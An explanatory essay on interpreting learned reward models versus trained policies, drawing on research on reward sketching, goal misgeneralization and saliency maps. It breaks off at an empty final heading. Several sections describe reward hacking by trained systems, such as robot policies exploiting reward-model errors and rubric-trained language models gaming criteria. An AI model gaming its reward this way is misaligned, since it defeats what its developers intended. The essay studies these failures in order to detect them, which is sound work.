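# Explaining what a reward model values versus explaining why a policy acted

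## Reward, value and policy: three things an explanation can be about

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. The system acts, a rule gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Engineers have trained game players, robot arms and chat assistants such as ChatGPT this way. When such a system does something nobody wanted, an investigator can look for the cause in the scoring rule or in the trained system. Many training methods also produce a third object, a running forecast of the score still to come, and researchers have tried to explain it too.

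### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the terms with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the situation the system faces, here the room temperature. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is a number given at each step, here 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *reward function* is the rule that produces this number, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random and the temperature swings. After many rounds the policy settles on something like "on below 70°, off otherwise".

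The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value function*, V(s) = E[G | s], is the expected return G from state s under a given policy. Engineers call a learned estimate of it the *critic*.

Suppose the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on, cools by one degree per step with it off, and γ is 0.9. At 65° the reward is 0. Under the sensible policy, the room reaches 68° three steps later and stays in the rewarded band, so the value of 65° is 0.9³ / (1 − 0.9) = 7.29. Under a policy that never switches the heater on, the value of 65° is 0, even though the reward function is the same. An explanation of a critic therefore mixes facts about the reward with facts about the policy and how quickly the room heats up.

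For a language model, the state is usually the user's prompt and the action is the whole answer. The answer gets a single reward, and engineers usually set the discount factor γ to 1.

### What exists during training, and what remains

Chat assistants made it common to learn the reward function from people. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The PPO algorithm, the most complex set-up that Lambert describes, keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, a frozen copy of the policy from before training (used to limit how far the policy drifts), the reward model and the critic. Engineers hold the reward model fixed so that the training target stays the same, but they keep updating the critic because, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026)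 explains, the expected return changes whenever the policy does.

After training, developers usually deploy only the policy, though they can keep the reward model running to rank several candidate answers and show the best one. The critic in particular is often used only during training. In *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends sequences of study topics, the critic receives a simulated student's changing mastery at every step, while the policy receives only the student's starting level and runs without the simulator once deployed. An explanation of that critic could cite information that the policy never had. Other systems have no critic to explain, such as those trained with GRPO, an algorithm now common for language models. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes omitting the critic as a way to cut training cost.

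The reward need not be a network either. Verma separates training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test or a check that the final answer matches exactly. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses both kinds of grader. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checks and test cases can score the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the company replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs one number, with rubrics it wrote. The policy network itself judges answers by these rubrics, and the company trains it to judge and to answer together. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 also appear to use rubric-like criteria, though their developers often document the practice only in part.

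"Explaining the reward" can mean reading code, reading a rubric, or probing a network with millions or billions of parameters. Anyone can read a rubric, but the rubric alone doesn't fully explain the reward, which also depends on how a language model applies it.

### Observing a contribution and testing a cause

*Attribution* methods divide a network's output among the parts of its input, or among its internal components. A common version uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input number. When the input is an image, researchers draw the result over it as a *saliency map*, bright where the output is sensitive. Occlusion, a cruder version, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. A *counterfactual input* is one that a researcher alters to test a particular hypothesis, for instance that the network responds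 to one object and not to its neighbour.

Gradients and counterfactuals can give different explanations even for the thermostat. The heater is on at 65° and still on at 65.1°, so the gradient of the action with respect to temperature is zero. Yet temperature alone determines the action, and changing it to 75° turns the heater off.

A second difficulty arises when two inputs move together. Suppose the thermostat has two thermometers, one in the bedroom with the heater and one in the hallway, and is trained with the door open so that the readings always agree. Observing it under those conditions cannot show which thermometer the policy uses. If it is then given readings of 75° for the bedroom and 65° for the hallway, the heater's response is evidence of which one it uses. The problem is worse with images, because a bright patch on a saliency map may contain several objects that always appeared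 together in training.

For this reason, careful researchers treat a map as a source of hypotheses. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) reports that Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, first used saliency and occlusion maps to find flaws in a learned reward, then validated the findings with handmade inputs.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

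Designers have an objective in mind and build a reward to express it. The trained policy behaves as if it had some objective, which may match neither the designers' objective nor the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses these distinctions to identify two failures.

*Reward hacking* is getting high reward in a way the designers did not want, by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Shah and colleagues call it specification gaming. It requires a gap between what the designers had in mind and what they built. *Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a wrong goal in new situations even though the training reward was correct, so the gap is between the reward and the policy. "Competent" excludes systems that break down or act at random, and Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have carried out the intended task in the new situation. "Goal"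 here describes behaviour, so a policy has a goal if it performs some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task.

The two-thermometer house can produce every combination. The designers want the bedroom at 70°. Training takes place with the door open, but afterwards somebody half closes it, and now the hallway is at 70° only when the bedroom is at 80°.

| | Policy pursues what the reward measures | Policy pursues something else |
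|---|---|---|
| **Reward right** (reads the bedroom thermometer) | Intended result: bedroom at 70°, reward high | Goal misgeneralization: hallway at 70°, bedroom at 80°, reward low |
| **Reward wrong** (reads the hallway thermometer) | Reward hacking: hallway at 70°, bedroom at 80°, reward high | Both faults at once: the policy may hold the bedroom at 70° by luck, with reward low |

In two of the cells the thermostat behaves identically and the bedroom is equally hot, but the scores differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of failure. A policy that exploits a misspecified reward still scores highly on it, while a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it. Diagnosing the failure therefore requires examining both the behaviour and the reward function.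 The remedies also differ, because correcting the reward doesn't help a policy whose reward was already correct.

The cell with both faults is easy to overlook. Someone who read only the reward function would wrongly predict a hot bedroom, at least until further training with the door half closed taught the policy to follow the hallway temperature.

Both failures have occurred in real training runs. Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges who had the rubric preferred a language model after training, while judges without it preferred the model from before. The gains were concentrated on criteria that test for the presence of something in the answer. Reading such a rubric would show what it rewards, but little about how far a policy can satisfy it while writing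 worse answers. The standard example of goal misgeneralization is a video-game agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where its coin had always been during training.

Some cases are hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training contained few harmful questions, so the feedback was as consistent with "give an informative answer" as with the intended goal. They also point out that OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters preferred answers like this one, the reward itself was at fault. The answer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

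### Why neither target determines the other

Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An agent can reach three states, and its user prefers A to B and B to C. The agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. It goes to A, so it does well in every test in that environment. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

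Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited observation of an optimal policy is consistent with many different rewards. Part of the ambiguity arises because an action's outcome can be random. Suppose that switching on the heater at 67° brings the room to 68° half the time and has no effect otherwise. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.5, as does a reward of 0 for success and 1 for failure, so the same actions are optimal under both. In a house where the heater always works, the first reward gives 1 for that step and the second gives 0. Skalse and colleagues show that for a broad class of data sources, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds to actions differently from the old one.

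Other differences between rewards never matter to the best policy, however the environment changes. The main example is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over a run of T steps, the added terms cancel in sequence, leaving γ^T · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose, so every policy's return from a given starting state shifts by the same amount.

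For the thermostat, let Φ be minus the distance from 70°. With γ at 0.9, warming from 65° to 66° earns an extra 1.4 and cooling back loses 0.5. Moving back and forth forever adds exactly 5 to the discounted total, but so does every other policy that starts at 65°, so the shaping gives no incentive to do it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive constant can make the resulting policy suboptimal.

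Shaping can mislead anyone who explains a reward by looking at its outputs. The shaped thermostat is rewarded for each degree of warming and the original is not, so someone reading the raw numbers, or a saliency map made from them, could wrongly conclude that the two rewards favour different things. In the A, B, C case, the rewards really do differ, but the difference doesn't show in behaviour. Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC distance to ignore shaping and scale while registering differences that could matter.

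The inference fails in the other direction too, because one reward can train policies with different goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid where they gained 1 point for collecting an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. Shields protected against monsters but earned no points. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and another on episodes of 200 steps, in which the agents often destroyed all the monsters. In 200-step tests, the agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Both agents had the same reward function, so studying it could not have revealed this difference.

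Michaud, Gleave and Russell nevertheless suggest starting with the reward, because an objective may be simple even when the means of achieving it are complex. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable. They add that policies still need interpreting, because imperfect optimization causes failures of its own. Their argument is plausible for a thermostat or a unit test, where the reward is a few lines of code. It is weaker for chat assistants, whose reward models are usually language models with a different output layer, and weaker still for DeepSeek-V4, where the same network produces and judges the answers.

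## Robot arms: reward models learned from hand-drawn progress curves

A real robot arm gets no automatic score when it stacks one block on another, and scoring rules become hard to write by hand as tasks grow more complex. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people draw the reward instead, as a curve of the robot's progress. Their method, *reward sketching*, produces a reward model whose output anyone can compare with a human judgement, frame by frame.

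### From a drawn curve to a policy

A person first steers the arm by remote control through several examples of the new task. These recordings are added to a store of everything the robots have done, which also includes recordings of other tasks, of trained policies, and of a script that moves the gripper at random. An annotator takes an episode from the store, moves the cursor back and forth along the video, and draws a curve showing the progress at each moment on a scale from 0 to 1. A green band at the top of the drawing area marks frames in which the task is done. One annotator can label hundreds of frames a minute this way.

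The reward model learns from the curves. For each frame it takes in camera images and the arm's readings of its own position, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1. Cabi and colleagues did not train it to copy the drawn heights, because annotators agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often not on the overall scale. They trained it on the order. Write s(x) for the height drawn at frame x and r(x) for the network's output. Wherever the sketch puts frame q more than 0.2 above frame t of the same episode, the loss is

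L_rank = max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

This falls to zero once the network scores q at least 0.1 above t. A second loss concerns success:

L_success = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)) if s(x) > 0.85
L_success = max(0, r(x) − 0.7) if s(x) < 0.85

It pushes finished frames above 0.9 and all others below 0.7. The total is L_rank + 10 · L_success.

The trained reward model then scores all the stored episodes, whatever task they were recorded for. A policy learns from the scored episodes offline, without moving a robot.

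The store held more than 400 hours of robot experience. The main experiments used 193 hours with rigid coloured objects and 191 hours with a soft ball, a rope and a cloth. Annotators drew progress curves on 894 episodes for lifting a green object, 1,201 for stacking it on a red one and 585 for lifting the cloth, or roughly 2% to 3% of the episodes in the relevant dataset.

On the real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 50% with green objects it had never seen. Stacking succeeded in 60% and 40%, respectively. These four figures are each based on only ten starting positions. Cloth lifting succeeded in 74% of 50 trials. In a separate experiment, the reward model and policy were trained together while the robot practised inserting a USB key. Training started with 100 sketched demonstrations and added about 65 more sketches, and the robot passed 80% success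 within eight hours.

Cabi and colleagues write that their policies sometimes outperform human teleoperators, but their evidence is thin. They show one stacking episode in which the robot finishes sooner than a person, and they give no human success rate under the same test conditions. They do report that about 15% of the human demonstrations in their data fail.

### Laying one curve over the other

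An engineer can check the reward model before any policy has learned from it. They run it on episodes kept out of its training, about 10% of the total in this case, and plot its output over the hand-drawn curves. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes such a plot for a difficult insertion task. The curve from the paper's own model dropped at wrong insertions and misalignments, much as the human reference did, while an older model's curve followed the reference less closely.

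Here is an invented stacking episode in which the curves part.

| Time | What happens | Human sketch | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Gripper approaches the green block | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 6 s | Gripper holds the block | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 10 s | Block hangs over the red one | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 14 s | Gripper opens, block lands behind the red one | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| 18 s | Gripper has moved away | 0.15 | 0.93 |

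For the first ten seconds, the model's curve is 0.05 above the person's, and the loss is zero because the model ranks the frames in the right order. At 14 seconds, the model scores a dropped block as if it were stacked. The person rated the frame at 10 seconds well above this one, so the ranking loss for the pair is 0.92 − 0.70 + 0.1 = 0.32. The success loss is 0.92 − 0.7 = 0.22, which is weighted by a factor of 10.

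In such a plot, the order of the frames and the success threshold matter. Differences in height mean little because the training itself creates them. For example, a frame drawn at 0.80 should score below 0.7, and one drawn at 0.86 should score above 0.9.

Some evidence suggests that checking the reward this early is worthwhile. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated arms with reward models of varying accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated with the success of the resulting policy (r = 0.83). However, these models gave each episode a single score, so the result doesn't directly test frame-by-frame curves.

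### Policies that exploited the learned reward

A new policy will try things that the held-out recordings don't contain. Cabi and colleagues report that their early policies often exploited "delusions", undesired behaviours that the reward model scored highly. This is reward hacking, and they attribute it to sketches that covered too few situations. To repair a delusion, an annotator sketched progress curves for some of the episodes that contained it. The team then retrained the reward model and trained a new policy. They typically went through this cycle two or three times per task.

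In stacking, the first policy picked up the green block and dropped it, the second attempted to stack it, and the third succeeded. The later policies also had more recordings to learn from, so better rewards may not explain all the improvement. Cabi and colleagues don't count the delusions or describe particular ones, so it is hard to judge how many an engineer could have caught from the curves alone.

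Some errors in a reward model can be found without training a policy. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used an off-the-shelf vision-language model, a network that takes in both images and text, to judge whether a simulated arm had completed its task. The reward climbed during training, but the arm never succeeded. The model had often declared success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object. It made the same mistake on clips from a handful of human demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore had a second model rewrite the first model's instructions until false successes on those clips became rare, before training a policy.

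An engineer can search for reward errors in behavior outside the recordings. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes training a reward model on 500 sketches, then using it with a learned simulator to synthesize 200 trajectories, half with very high predicted rewards and half with very low ones. A person drew sketches for these too. If a trajectory scores highly but looks wrong to the annotator, the new sketch corrects the reward before a policy can exploit the error.

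### What a matching curve leaves open

In the invented episode, the plot shows when the model went wrong but not why. From the camera's position, the green block may appear to sit on the red one. The model may instead be responding to the open gripper or to the arm moving away, since its inputs include the arm's own readings. These cues appear at almost the same time, but an engineer could separate them with counterfactual inputs, for example by placing the green block behind the red one with the gripper still closed and scoring that frame. Saliency maps, covered in the next section, are another way to look for the feature the model is responding to.

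A single progress curve can also hide uncertainty. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that different stages of a task can look alike. If a model assigns equal probability to progress values of 0.2 and 0.8 and outputs their average, the curve shows 0.5, a stage the robot may not be near. Their model instead predicts a distribution over progress values and outputs the peak closest to its previous estimate.

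The reward curve predicts the policy's behavior poorly. Cabi and colleagues changed only the recordings from which the policy learned and kept the reward functions fixed, so an inspector would have seen the same reward curves in every case. With all the recordings, lifting succeeded in 80% of ordinary trials. With only the lifting episodes, it succeeded in none. Leaving out the random movements made no difference on ordinary objects but cut success on unseen ones from 50% to 20%.

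A policy's skill also affects whether it exploits an error. Suppose dropping the block behind the red one always scores 0.92, while proper stacking scores 0.95 when it works and 0.30 when it fails. If a policy stacks successfully 60% of the time, its stacking attempts average 0.69, so dropping the block scores higher. At 99% success, the average rises to about 0.94, and stacking becomes the better choice.

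An accurate progress curve can still train a bad policy if engineers convert it to reward carelessly. Tan and colleagues consider rewarding the robot for each increase in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With discounting, the total reward equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of all later progress scores, minus a constant, so the robot can get more reward by holding a plug safely beside its socket than by risking an insertion. Potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), removes this incentive, and the robot gets a separate reward of 1 for completing the task. On three real tasks, average success was 85.0% with shaping and 41.3% without it.

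Once a policy is running, the curve helps diagnose failures. A failed episode that still scores highly suggests reward hacking. A low score is harder to interpret, because the policy may have the wrong goal or may just be carrying out the right one badly.

### Sketches compared with pairwise preferences

The main alternative to sketching a progress curve is to show a person two clips and ask which is better, as developers of chat assistants do with pairs of answers. Each comparison gives one bit. A sketch of a 200-frame episode covers 19,900 pairs of frames, though only pairs whose sketched values differ clearly enough count in the loss. An inspector can also compare the model's curve with the sketch. A model trained on preferences can produce a curve too, but the human judgment applies to the whole clip, so the inspector can't use it to find the frame where the model went wrong.

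Sketches have their own weaknesses. The ranking loss compares frames only within an episode, whereas preferences can rank one attempt against another. Cabi and colleagues expect sketching to be hard for tasks that depend on speed or repeat in cycles, such as walking. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) reports that raters found continuous curves slow to draw and that consistency between raters was hard to achieve. The project switched to having raters mark only the moment of success.

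In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) combined progress labels with comparisons between whole attempts. They added the comparisons because progress labels are easy to make for successful demonstrations but ill-defined for failed attempts, where progress may rise and fall. They generated the comparisons automatically, for example by ranking a success above a failure or a video above a partly rewound copy. They tested how well each model ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts at unseen tasks, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The model trained on progress labels alone scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and also adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

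On successful videos, the scores of all three models correlated almost equally with time, at 0.93 to 0.95, so checking the curves only on those videos would have missed most of the difference between the models.

### Learned progress rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems usually train one vision-language model to estimate progress on many tasks from video and a written instruction. Hand-drawn curves remain one of several sources of labels in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026). The most common automatic method labels progress by elapsed time, so the halfway point of a successful demonstration counts as 50% progress. This takes almost no effort, but it teaches the model that progress keeps rising. *Yuheng* (2026) describes the resulting bias as optimism about attempts that stall or go backwards.

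*ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses human takeovers to label real failures with little effort. When a person takes over from a struggling robot, the moments before the takeover probably show no progress and the moments after it show recovery. The exact rate of decline is unknown, so the loss requires only that predicted progress before the takeover be negative.

In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced numerical scoring with simpler judgements. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and which stretches go badly, and a fixed rule turns the marks into a progress curve. In a study with 12 annotators and 100 recordings, reviewers accepted 90% of these annotations without revision, compared with 76% when annotators assigned progress scores directly. Annotators spent 1.5 minutes per minute of video with the new method and 2.6 with direct scoring.

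The resulting model is also easier to inspect than a progress curve alone, because it identifies the unfinished subtask and estimates progress within it. With six of nine subtasks done and the seventh half finished, overall progress is 6.5/9. If the robot drops the screw, progress falls to 6/9. When a score is wrong, an engineer can see whether the model chose the wrong subtask or misjudged progress within the right one.

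The broadest test so far suggests caution about all such curves. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to help select training data. But frame-by-frame scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task, and no evaluator signalled when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the attempt.

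Picking up the wrong object is a recurring failure. In the *Robometer* experiments, the rival RoboReward model often gave this error top scores. A policy trained on those scores succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 85% for one trained on *Robometer*'s rewards. The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues also cites a case in which training against a fixed learned reward raised both task success and wrong-object failures. A progress curve would expose this error only if the test episodes included a robot competently handling the wrong object.

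## Gridworlds and Atari: saliency maps of learned reward functions

A progress curve shows when a reward model goes wrong, but not which part of the image caused the error. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell looked for the cause in small gridworlds and two Atari games, where they knew the true reward and could check a learned one against it. Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs showed that some reward models had learned strange rules. Policies trained on those rules still did fairly well in several tests, which no one could have predicted from the maps.

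### Is the reward easier to understand than the policy?

Michaud and colleagues illustrate their argument for starting with the reward with an example from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict the destination. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to grow more complex slowly, if at all, while agents' methods could become much more intricate. They still don't expect the objectives to be simple.

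Examining the reward function directly also lets engineers look for errors in it before they train a policy. If a policy behaves badly, either the reward was wrong or training failed to find a good policy for it, and engineers often can't tell which by watching the policy.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives the argument some mathematical support. One of its examples amounts to a row of n switches, where each action flips two and the reward is 1 when all are off. Checking for the reward is easy, but the optimal value function depends on whether the agent can ever turn everything off. It can do so from 1100 in one action but never from 1110, because flipping two switches always leaves an odd number on. A logic circuit with a fixed number of layers needs an exponentially growing number of gates to tell odd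 from even. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar gap for a broader class of environments. In simulated robot tasks, they also found that neural networks approximated the reward more accurately than the optimal value of each action.

But this result is about value functions, and a policy can be simple even when its value function isn't. In the switch example, an optimal policy is to turn off any two switches that are on, and to change nothing once all are off. If an odd number of switches are on at the start, no policy gets any reward, so the same rule is optimal too.

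A more serious objection, already raised for chat assistants, is that the learned reward may itself be a large network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models of chat assistants, describes them as the part of the training process whose mechanisms are least understood. The library can split a reward score into contributions from the network's internal components that add up to the score. On two production reward models, these contributions did not predict which components mattered in causal tests. Michaud and colleagues applied their methods only to rewards, not to a policy, so they did not compare the two.

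### Gradients, blurring and hand-made inputs

Michaud and colleagues recorded an expert policy, labelled each transition with the true reward, and trained a network to predict the label. This was an easy task, since the labels contained no errors or biases from human raters. If a network learns a strange rule under these conditions, one trained on noisy human judgements probably can too.

For the grid rooms, they computed the gradient of the predicted reward with respect to every pixel. This suits images in which each pixel is a separate object or an empty square. In an Atari game, a single object covers a block of pixels, and changing one pixel may have no effect. For these games, they used a form of occlusion that blurs each region instead of covering it, which other researchers had developed for Atari policies. Blurring removes information about an object's exact position and, when the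 input contains several successive frames, its motion.

Using counterfactual inputs to test an interpretation of a saliency map took longer because someone had to design each input. Michaud and colleagues also tried several more elaborate attribution methods, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, but found that they performed poorly.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

The first room, *CoinFlipGoal*, is an 11 × 11 greyscale image containing an agent and a goal block. At the start of each episode, the goal appears at random in the top left or the bottom right. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal, and 0 otherwise.

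For each transition, the reward model received an image from before the move and one from after. The program that computes the true reward finds the goal in the first image, then checks whether the agent covers that square in the second. The learned model's gradient was far larger for the second image than for the first, so the model was probably not computing reward this way.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a shortcut. The goal disappears from view when the agent covers it, so a network can predict the reward from the second image alone by outputting 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if none is. They built three transitions to test this guess.

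| Altered transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere in the room | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Well below 0 |

All three results fit the shortcut. In the last one, the output fell below 0 as goals were added, whereas a simple test for a visible goal would have given 0. The network therefore seems to start from a positive number and subtract something for the goals it detects.

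The gradient map showed which image mattered, but it could not show whether a visible goal raised or lowered the reward, or what would happen with two visible goals.

### The wrong reward trains a good policy

Michaud and colleagues then built *TwoGoals*, a room with a goal in both corners. The true reward is again 1 for reaching either goal. The learned reward, trained only on CoinFlipGoal, was about 0 when the agent reached a goal, because the other goal was still in view, and slightly negative elsewhere. Although nearly all of these values were wrong, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as those trained on the true reward.

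An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the learned reward is 0 on a goal and −0.2 elsewhere, and an episode lasts ten steps. An agent that reaches a goal at step 4 and stays there collects −0.6, while one that never reaches a goal collects −2. Their true returns are 7 and 0. The difference between the agents is only 1.4 under the learned reward, compared with 7 under the true one, but both rewards favor reaching a goal as early as possible.

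The same learned reward would fail in other rooms. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. For the rest of the episode, the learned reward would be about 1 at every step, while the true reward would be 0. In a room with one goal, covering the goal and destroying it both leave no goal in view, so the agent would probably go to the goal or the object, whichever was closer. With two goals, covering one leaves the other visible, so destroying both would give a higher learned reward.

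An agent that did this would be reward hacking. Watching policies in CoinFlipGoal or TwoGoals would not have revealed this fault. The counterfactual with no goal in the room did, but someone had to imagine a situation in which the fault would matter.

### The score display in Seaquest

In the Atari experiments, the true reward was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. Each input consisted of the four latest frames. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the occlusion map was usually brightest around the ball. This makes sense because the player is about to score when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the brightest region was the score display.

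The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Breakout updates it one step after the reward, too late to help predict the reward. Seaquest updates it immediately, so a network can predict the reward just by detecting that the digits have changed. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score display, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same and the Seaquest model's became much noisier, so the saliency maps had correctly indicated which model depended on the display.

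They recommend hiding the score when testing reward learning on Atari games, because otherwise a network can succeed without learning much about the game. Brown, Goo and colleagues had already hidden the score and the number of lives, and published attention maps of their learned rewards, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) also masks the score, because reward models often focus on it.

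Michaud and colleagues next trained policies with and without the display, using either the true reward or a reward model trained with the display present. The table shows the true return of each policy after ten million steps.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
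| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

When the score was hidden, policies trained on the learned reward lost 24% of their return in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although the occlusion maps suggest that only the Seaquest reward should suffer. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse, even though hiding the score cannot change that reward. In Seaquest, policies trained on the learned reward did better relative to those trained on the true reward when the score was hidden than when it was visible. The table has one figure per condition and no measure of spread, so these differences may partly reflect chance. Still, they give no sign that hiding the score, its most salient input, ruined the learned reward in Seaquest.

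Brown and colleagues had found a similar mismatch. Their learned rewards predicted the true return poorly in two games, Q\*bert and Hero. The Hero policy scored 0, but the Q\*bert policy scored about 32,346 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. The best Q\*bert demonstration had scored 800.

### Changes in reward that don't change behaviour

Michaud and colleagues attribute the mismatch to saliency methods treating every change in output as equally important. The size of a change in reward doesn't determine whether it affects the policy. Suppose an agent can end an episode in one of three places, with rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0. Multiplying all three by 100 makes the first two rewards much larger, but the agent still goes to the first place. Swapping the first two rewards changes each by only 0.01, but the agent now goes to the second place.

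Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the maps highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. That description is a little generous, since they also warn that the methods may fail to reveal problems and could create a false sense of security. They suggest that better methods should account for which differences between rewards can affect behaviour, as EPIC distance does. But EPIC needs a second reward for comparison, and engineers usually learn a reward because they can't write down the true one to compare it with.

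### Simplifying the reward before viewing it

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use the fact that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Many rewards are equivalent in this sense, so an investigator can search among them for one that is easy to read and view that instead.

The method chooses the potential that minimizes J(r′), a proxy for how hard the shaped reward r′ is to read. One version of J is the average size of the reward, E|r′|. Minimizing it pushes most rewards towards zero and leaves a few transitions to look at. Another is the average difference between consecutive rewards. Minimizing that favours a smooth curve with a trend that is easy to follow. The method only needs to query the original reward, so it works on any kind of network.

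For example, the shaped thermostat from the first section earns 1.4 for warming from 65° to 66° because somebody added a potential equal to minus the distance from 70°. If the search finds the opposite potential, the distance itself, it adds 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4. The reward for this step returns to 0, and only the reward for being near the target is left.

Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal. They disguised this reward with several kinds of shaping, including a random potential that made the picture very confusing. Preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path, which is harder because many squares carry a reward.

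Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some on comparisons between pairs of trajectories and others on expert demonstrations. Preprocessing tended to make the goal somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from comparisons, but the pictures were still very noisy. The rewards learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In mountain car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, the simplified curves were noisy but much easier to read than the originals.

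When Jenner and Gleave preprocessed disguised versions of the true mountain-car reward, the results were mostly clean. Any noise that remains after preprocessing a learned reward is therefore probably a real error and not harmless shaping. The error may still do no damage in a particular task, because shaping covers only changes that are safe in every possible environment. Jenner and Gleave therefore describe their set of equivalent rewards as too small for some purposes. They also describe it as too large in one respect, since two equivalent rewards can differ in how easily a training algorithm finds the optimal policy.

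Preprocessing would probably have clarified the TwoGoals result, although Jenner and Gleave did not try it. With γ at 0.9, a constant potential of −2 adds 0.2 to every reward. This turns the invented values of −0.2 and 0 into 0 and 0.2, which is the true reward on a smaller scale. The simplified picture would correctly show that the reward is safe in that room, but it would show no sign of the goal-destroying object, because one goal is always visible in TwoGoals.

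### Pairs of contrasting trajectories

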